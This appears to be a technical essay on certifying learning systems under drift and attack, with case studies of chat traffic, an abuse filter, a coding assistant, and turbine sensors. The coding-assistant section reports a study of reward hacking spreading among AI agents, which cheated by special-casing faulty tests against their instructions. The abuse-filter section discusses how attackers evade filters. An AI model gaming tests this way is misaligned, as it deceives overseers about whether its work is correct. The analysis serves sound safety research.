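Usage shifts in different directions on different services. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) finds that users of Microsoft's M365 Copilot moved from lookups towards drafting between June and September 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, reports that early personal use was mostly writing and technical help, and that information seeking grew later. An operator therefore can't safely use another service's drift rate.

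Public data can also mislead. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) reports growing self-expression in 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat over-represents heavy users, and that its later months contain huge spikes of near-identical prompts that look automated. Their main analysis excludes data from September 2024 onwards. Seegmiller and Preum measured the effects of shift using prompts that end in May 2024, before that cutoff, but these prompts still over-represent heavy users.

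Use also changes much faster than these trends suggest. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) finds that the share of conversations with its Claude models that are personal rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. This overnight shift of almost 15 points is nearly as large as the six-month change in Bing Copilot. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and they fell sharply on April 16.

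### A frozen chat model with a changing public

A slow-drift model describes the gradual trend in traffic but not the sudden change at the weekend. Smoothness describes the weekend well because it limits how much more common a request can become, however quickly that happens. If average traffic is the base measure and no kind of request becomes more than eight times as common as it is on average, the smoothness parameter σ is 1/8.

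Smoothness gives a simple certificate even for a model that never updates. It limits how much more common any set of requests can become, including the set that the model gets wrong. If the model errs on 1% of average traffic and σ is 1/8, it errs on at most 8% of requests on any day. It would reach 8% only if all its errors concerned subjects that peak together, such as tax.

The operator can separate the trend from the weekly cycle by comparing whole weeks. Suppose a model errs on 2% of one week's requests, and the mix of requests then shifts by 0.1 points a day. The error rate can rise by at most 0.1 points a day, so ten weeks later it is at most 9%. It would rise that fast only if the model were right on all the requests that disappeared and wrong on all those that replaced them.

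An operator could also keep the network frozen and update a small correction layer around it. At a million requests a day, the same drift is one part in a billion per request. If the layer's loss is convex, applying the bound of Mohri and Muñoz Medina to the last 2.1 million requests gives a certified loss only 0.3 points above the measured one. But those requests cover about two days, so on a Saturday nearly all of them come from weekdays. The shift from weekday to weekend requests could be 50 times as large as the certified margin. Using separate layers for weekdays and weekends would avoid this problem.

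The slow-drift model fails when a product release or a news event changes the data suddenly. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that requests involving images and other media grew to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after the company released a new image generator in April 2026. A developer knows when its own releases will happen, but news is harder to plan for because it can change the correct answer to a question that people were already asking. For example, an election can change the correct answer to a question about who holds an office overnight, even if the mix of questions stays the same.

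### An abuse filter under attack

An abuse filter blocks messages such as threats or requests for help with crime. The filter does not change the label of a given message (abusive or not), but it strongly affects which messages it receives as inputs, because attackers study which ones get through.

The smoothness assumption can allow for an attacker who keeps sending the same message. The base measure μ can give half its mass to that message and half to ordinary traffic. No event is then more than twice as likely as it is under μ, so σ is 1/2. This matches practice, since a filter that keeps learning can block the message once someone has reported it.

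An attacker who writes a new message every round is a different matter:

1. If the attacker sends message x with certainty, smoothness requires 1 ≤ μ(x)/σ, so μ must give x a mass of at least σ.
2. The base measure is the same in every round, so after T different messages it must give each of them at least σ.
3. These masses add up to at most 1, so σ is at most 1/T.

The efficient algorithm of Voitovych and colleagues has regret of about d√(T/σ) for VC dimension d, and the best possible rate is √(dT/σ). With σ = 1/T, these become dT and T√d, so both are vacuous.

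Between these extremes, the number of different hostile messages determines the bound. The table uses the best possible rate for a million rounds and d = 10, leaves out constants and logarithms, and reserves half of μ for ordinary traffic.

| Different hostile messages | σ | Regret bound per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.45% |
| 100 | 1/200 | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | 1/20,000 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 1/2,000,000 | 450% |

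No proof could establish a guarantee for every class in the last row, because the halving attack on thresholds also sends a new input in every round. The finite length of real messages hardly limits an attacker, since a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^150 different 50-word messages.

If the learner knew the base measure μ, a σ of 1/T would add only a logarithmic factor to the bound. But the operator would need a list of the attacker's future messages to know μ here. If the attacker reacts to the filter's answers, σ can be far smaller than 1/T, because μ must cover every message the attacker might send, including those it would have sent if the filter had answered differently.

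The unrestricted adversary is therefore the right model for hostile messages, and the operator has to simplify the filter instead of restricting the data. Suppose a fixed program sorts every message into one of 1,000 categories, and an online learner decides whether to block each category. Running exponential weights separately in each category takes little computation. Over a million messages, the total regret is at most about 18,600 errors, or 1.9% of messages, whatever the attackers write, as long as the true labels arrive.

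This guarantee is of little use when a category mixes abusive and harmless messages, because even the best fixed rule then makes many errors. Attackers have good reason to look for such categories. Finer categories would separate the messages better but raise the regret bound, which grows with the square root of the number of categories.

### A coding assistant trained on its users' reactions

With a coding assistant such as Cursor's Composer, which can change every five hours, the labels react to the assistant's past behavior more than the inputs do. Whether a programmer keeps an edit depends partly on how much they trust the assistant after its earlier edits, while the tasks depend mainly on the programmer's job. The data model with smoothed inputs and reacting labels therefore fits best, although its bounds limit ordinary regret and not policy regret.

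The fit worsens as the assistant does more of the work. Users now typically respond to a suggested edit within an hour, according to Jackson and colleagues, who expect agents to run longer tasks in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often. More of the code the assistant reads will then be code it wrote, so its inputs will depend on its earlier outputs even if users don't change.

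Copies of an assistant can also influence one another through shared code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that passed the faulty test, for example by recognising the test's input and returning the expected answer, which the instructions forbade.

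In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

The comparison between neighbours doesn't by itself prove contagion, since some problems may lead more agents to cheat. Vaid's controlled experiments provide better evidence. The share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated was 9% when a shared record of teammates' work contained no cheats marked as accepted, and 86% when it contained one.

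If 256 agents each cheated independently with probability 2%, the chance that 30% of them cheated in the same round would be below 10^(−60). A safety case that assumes sabotage takes many bad actions would have to rule out cheating that spreads between agents.

Dependence also weakens tests. If each group of 256 agents always behaved alike, 10,000 test runs would amount to only 39 independent tests, and the 95% margin of error would grow from 1.4 points to about 22. Testing copies in isolation would not reveal this dependence.

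How serious this is depends on the model and the task. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the fault in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on a second problem. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat that enters training data would have lasting effects. This question matters especially for an assistant that trains on accepted work.

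### A network reading physical sensors

Suppose a network reads temperature and vibration sensors on a turbine and predicts whether a bearing is cracked. The prediction does not affect the label, because it does not change the bearing's condition. It does not affect later inputs either, unless engineers slow the turbine after a warning or the network controls its speed.

A conditional simulator fits this case well, because engineers can often model how a machine's state changes. Smoothness fits less well when there are many sensors, because σ shrinks exponentially with their number. The simulator that Voitovych and colleagues built for linear systems with random noise avoids this problem. With 100 measured quantities, such a system has at most 10,000 unknown coefficients, and one simulator can cover all their possible values within a known range. Their guarantee also does not depend on how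 quickly the effect of the system's past states fades.

But the simulator must be very accurate. Suppose a thermometer's random noise has standard deviation s, and its readings differ from the simulator's by a constant offset b. Each reading then adds b²/(2s²) to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The regret bound stayed at 2% for a VC dimension of 100 with a divergence of three millionths per round, and staying within that limit requires b to be at most about 0.0025 × s. If the noise is 0.1 °C, the offset can be at most about 0.00025 °C.

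A simulator that estimates the offset from past readings avoids most of this accumulated divergence. For one constant offset, the total divergence grows roughly as half the natural logarithm of the number of readings, reaching about 7 after a million. The regret bound is then about 2.8%, ignoring constants. But the simulator has to include the kinds of fault the sensor develops. If it allows only for a constant offset and the sensor slowly corrodes, the divergence starts to add up again.

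Operators can check much of this by comparing sensors with a reference instrument and replaying old data in the order it arrived. *TokaMark* (2026), a benchmark for models of plasma in the MAST fusion device, splits its data both randomly and by time, and describes the time-ordered split as harder and more realistic. *Drift Happens* (2026) tests how well different network designs withstand change by training networks on earlier periods and testing them on later ones. It measures the decline against held-out examples from the training periods.

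### What logs can reveal

Outside physics, assumptions about data are much harder to check. To estimate σ or a drift rate, an operator has to compare the distributions of different rounds, but the log contains only one draw from each.

Suppose a log contains a million different messages. They could be independent draws from one fixed distribution, in which case σ is 1 and there is no drift. But someone could also have written the same list in advance and sent it in order. Each round's distribution then puts all its probability on a single message, so σ is at most one in a million, and successive distributions don't overlap. The log is identical in both cases, so no calculation based on it can distinguish the two. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) gives the same reason why the error due to drift can't be estimated from the data.

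The operator can compare one hour with the next by assuming that all the messages in an hour come from one distribution, as with the daily samples that Mohri and Muñoz Medina suggest. This assumption is plausible for ordinary users but not for attackers, who can change their approach between messages.

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, show what a learner can do with one draw per round. They assume that the draws are independent but that their distribution may change. Their algorithm decides how much past data to use:

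1. It starts with the most recent example.
2. It compares the latest r examples with the latest 2r, using the largest difference in average loss for any predictor in the class.
3. If sampling noise could explain the difference, it doubles r and repeats the comparison.
4. Otherwise it stops and learns from the latest r examples, because a substantial change must have occurred within the latest 2r.

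Up to a constant factor, the resulting error is as small as if the learner had known the drift in advance. This helps the operator choose training data but is less useful for a certificate, because the error bound still contains the unknown drift, so the operator can't use it to calculate how large the error might be. The constant is also large. The proof multiplies the sampling error by 21, so a sampling error of 0.2 points adds 4.2 points to the bound.

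An operator can also use logs to reject a smoothness assumption. Suppose two frozen filters disagree on 0.1% of reference traffic, which serves as the base measure. If later traffic is smooth with σ = 0.1, the filters disagree on at most 1% of later messages on average. Over 100,000 messages, that allows at most about 1,480 disagreements, with 99% confidence. If the operator counts 5,000 disagreements, the assumption is almost certainly false.

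This check needs no labels, and the quantity it measures matters because *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* proves that against an oblivious adversary, smoothness only has to hold for the regions where predictors in the class disagree. But the operator must choose the two filters before looking at the log, and a low count does not prove the assumption, because attackers may have found messages that both filters get wrong.

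Operators can learn more by adding randomness themselves. If reviewers label 10,000 requests chosen at random from last month's log, they can estimate that month's error rate with the same 1.4-point margin. This holds however the requests arose, because the sample was chosen at random. To find out whether users change their requests in response to the model, the operator can give randomly chosen users an older version for several weeks and compare what the two groups send. Neither method can show what will happen next month.

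### Mostly ordinary traffic with a few attackers

Many services face both slow drift and deliberate attacks. A mixed model treats most messages as draws from a slowly drifting distribution and lets an adversary choose the small remaining share.

Suppose the ordinary distribution changes by at most one part in a million per message. Without attackers, Mohri and Muñoz Medina's bound certified a convex loss 3.1 points above the measured one, using the last 21,000 messages. If attackers send 0.1% of the messages, about 21 of those are hostile. Rounds with hostile messages don't show how the learner would have done on ordinary ones, so the proof must assume the maximum loss of 1 in each. This adds 21/21,000, or 0.1 points, so the certified loss for ordinary messages is 3.2 points above the measured one. The bound holds even if the attackers react to everything the filter has done, because the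 proof only requires each ordinary message to be a new draw.

A few attackers therefore barely weaken the guarantee for ordinary users, but that guarantee does not limit errors on hostile messages. If 1,000 of a million messages are hostile and the filter lets them all through, it has failed at its main task, yet its overall error rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

Hostile messages need their own learner, as important questions did, and it must be very simple because there are few of them. A layer that makes a block-or-allow decision for each of ten categories has a regret of at most about 59 errors over 1,000 messages, or 5.9%. If the same layer handled all million messages, the bound would be about 1,860 errors, which is more than the number of hostile messages. The operator therefore has to send suspicious messages to a separate layer before knowing whether they are abusive, for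 example by selecting messages from new accounts or from users who keep rewording a blocked request.

Attackers who work out the selection rule can pose as ordinary users. Each percentage point of hostile messages in the ordinary traffic adds a point to the certified loss. A random audit can estimate this share. If reviewers find ten hostile messages among 10,000, the share is below about 0.17%, with 95% confidence. That figure covers only the period they sampled and the abuse they recognised.
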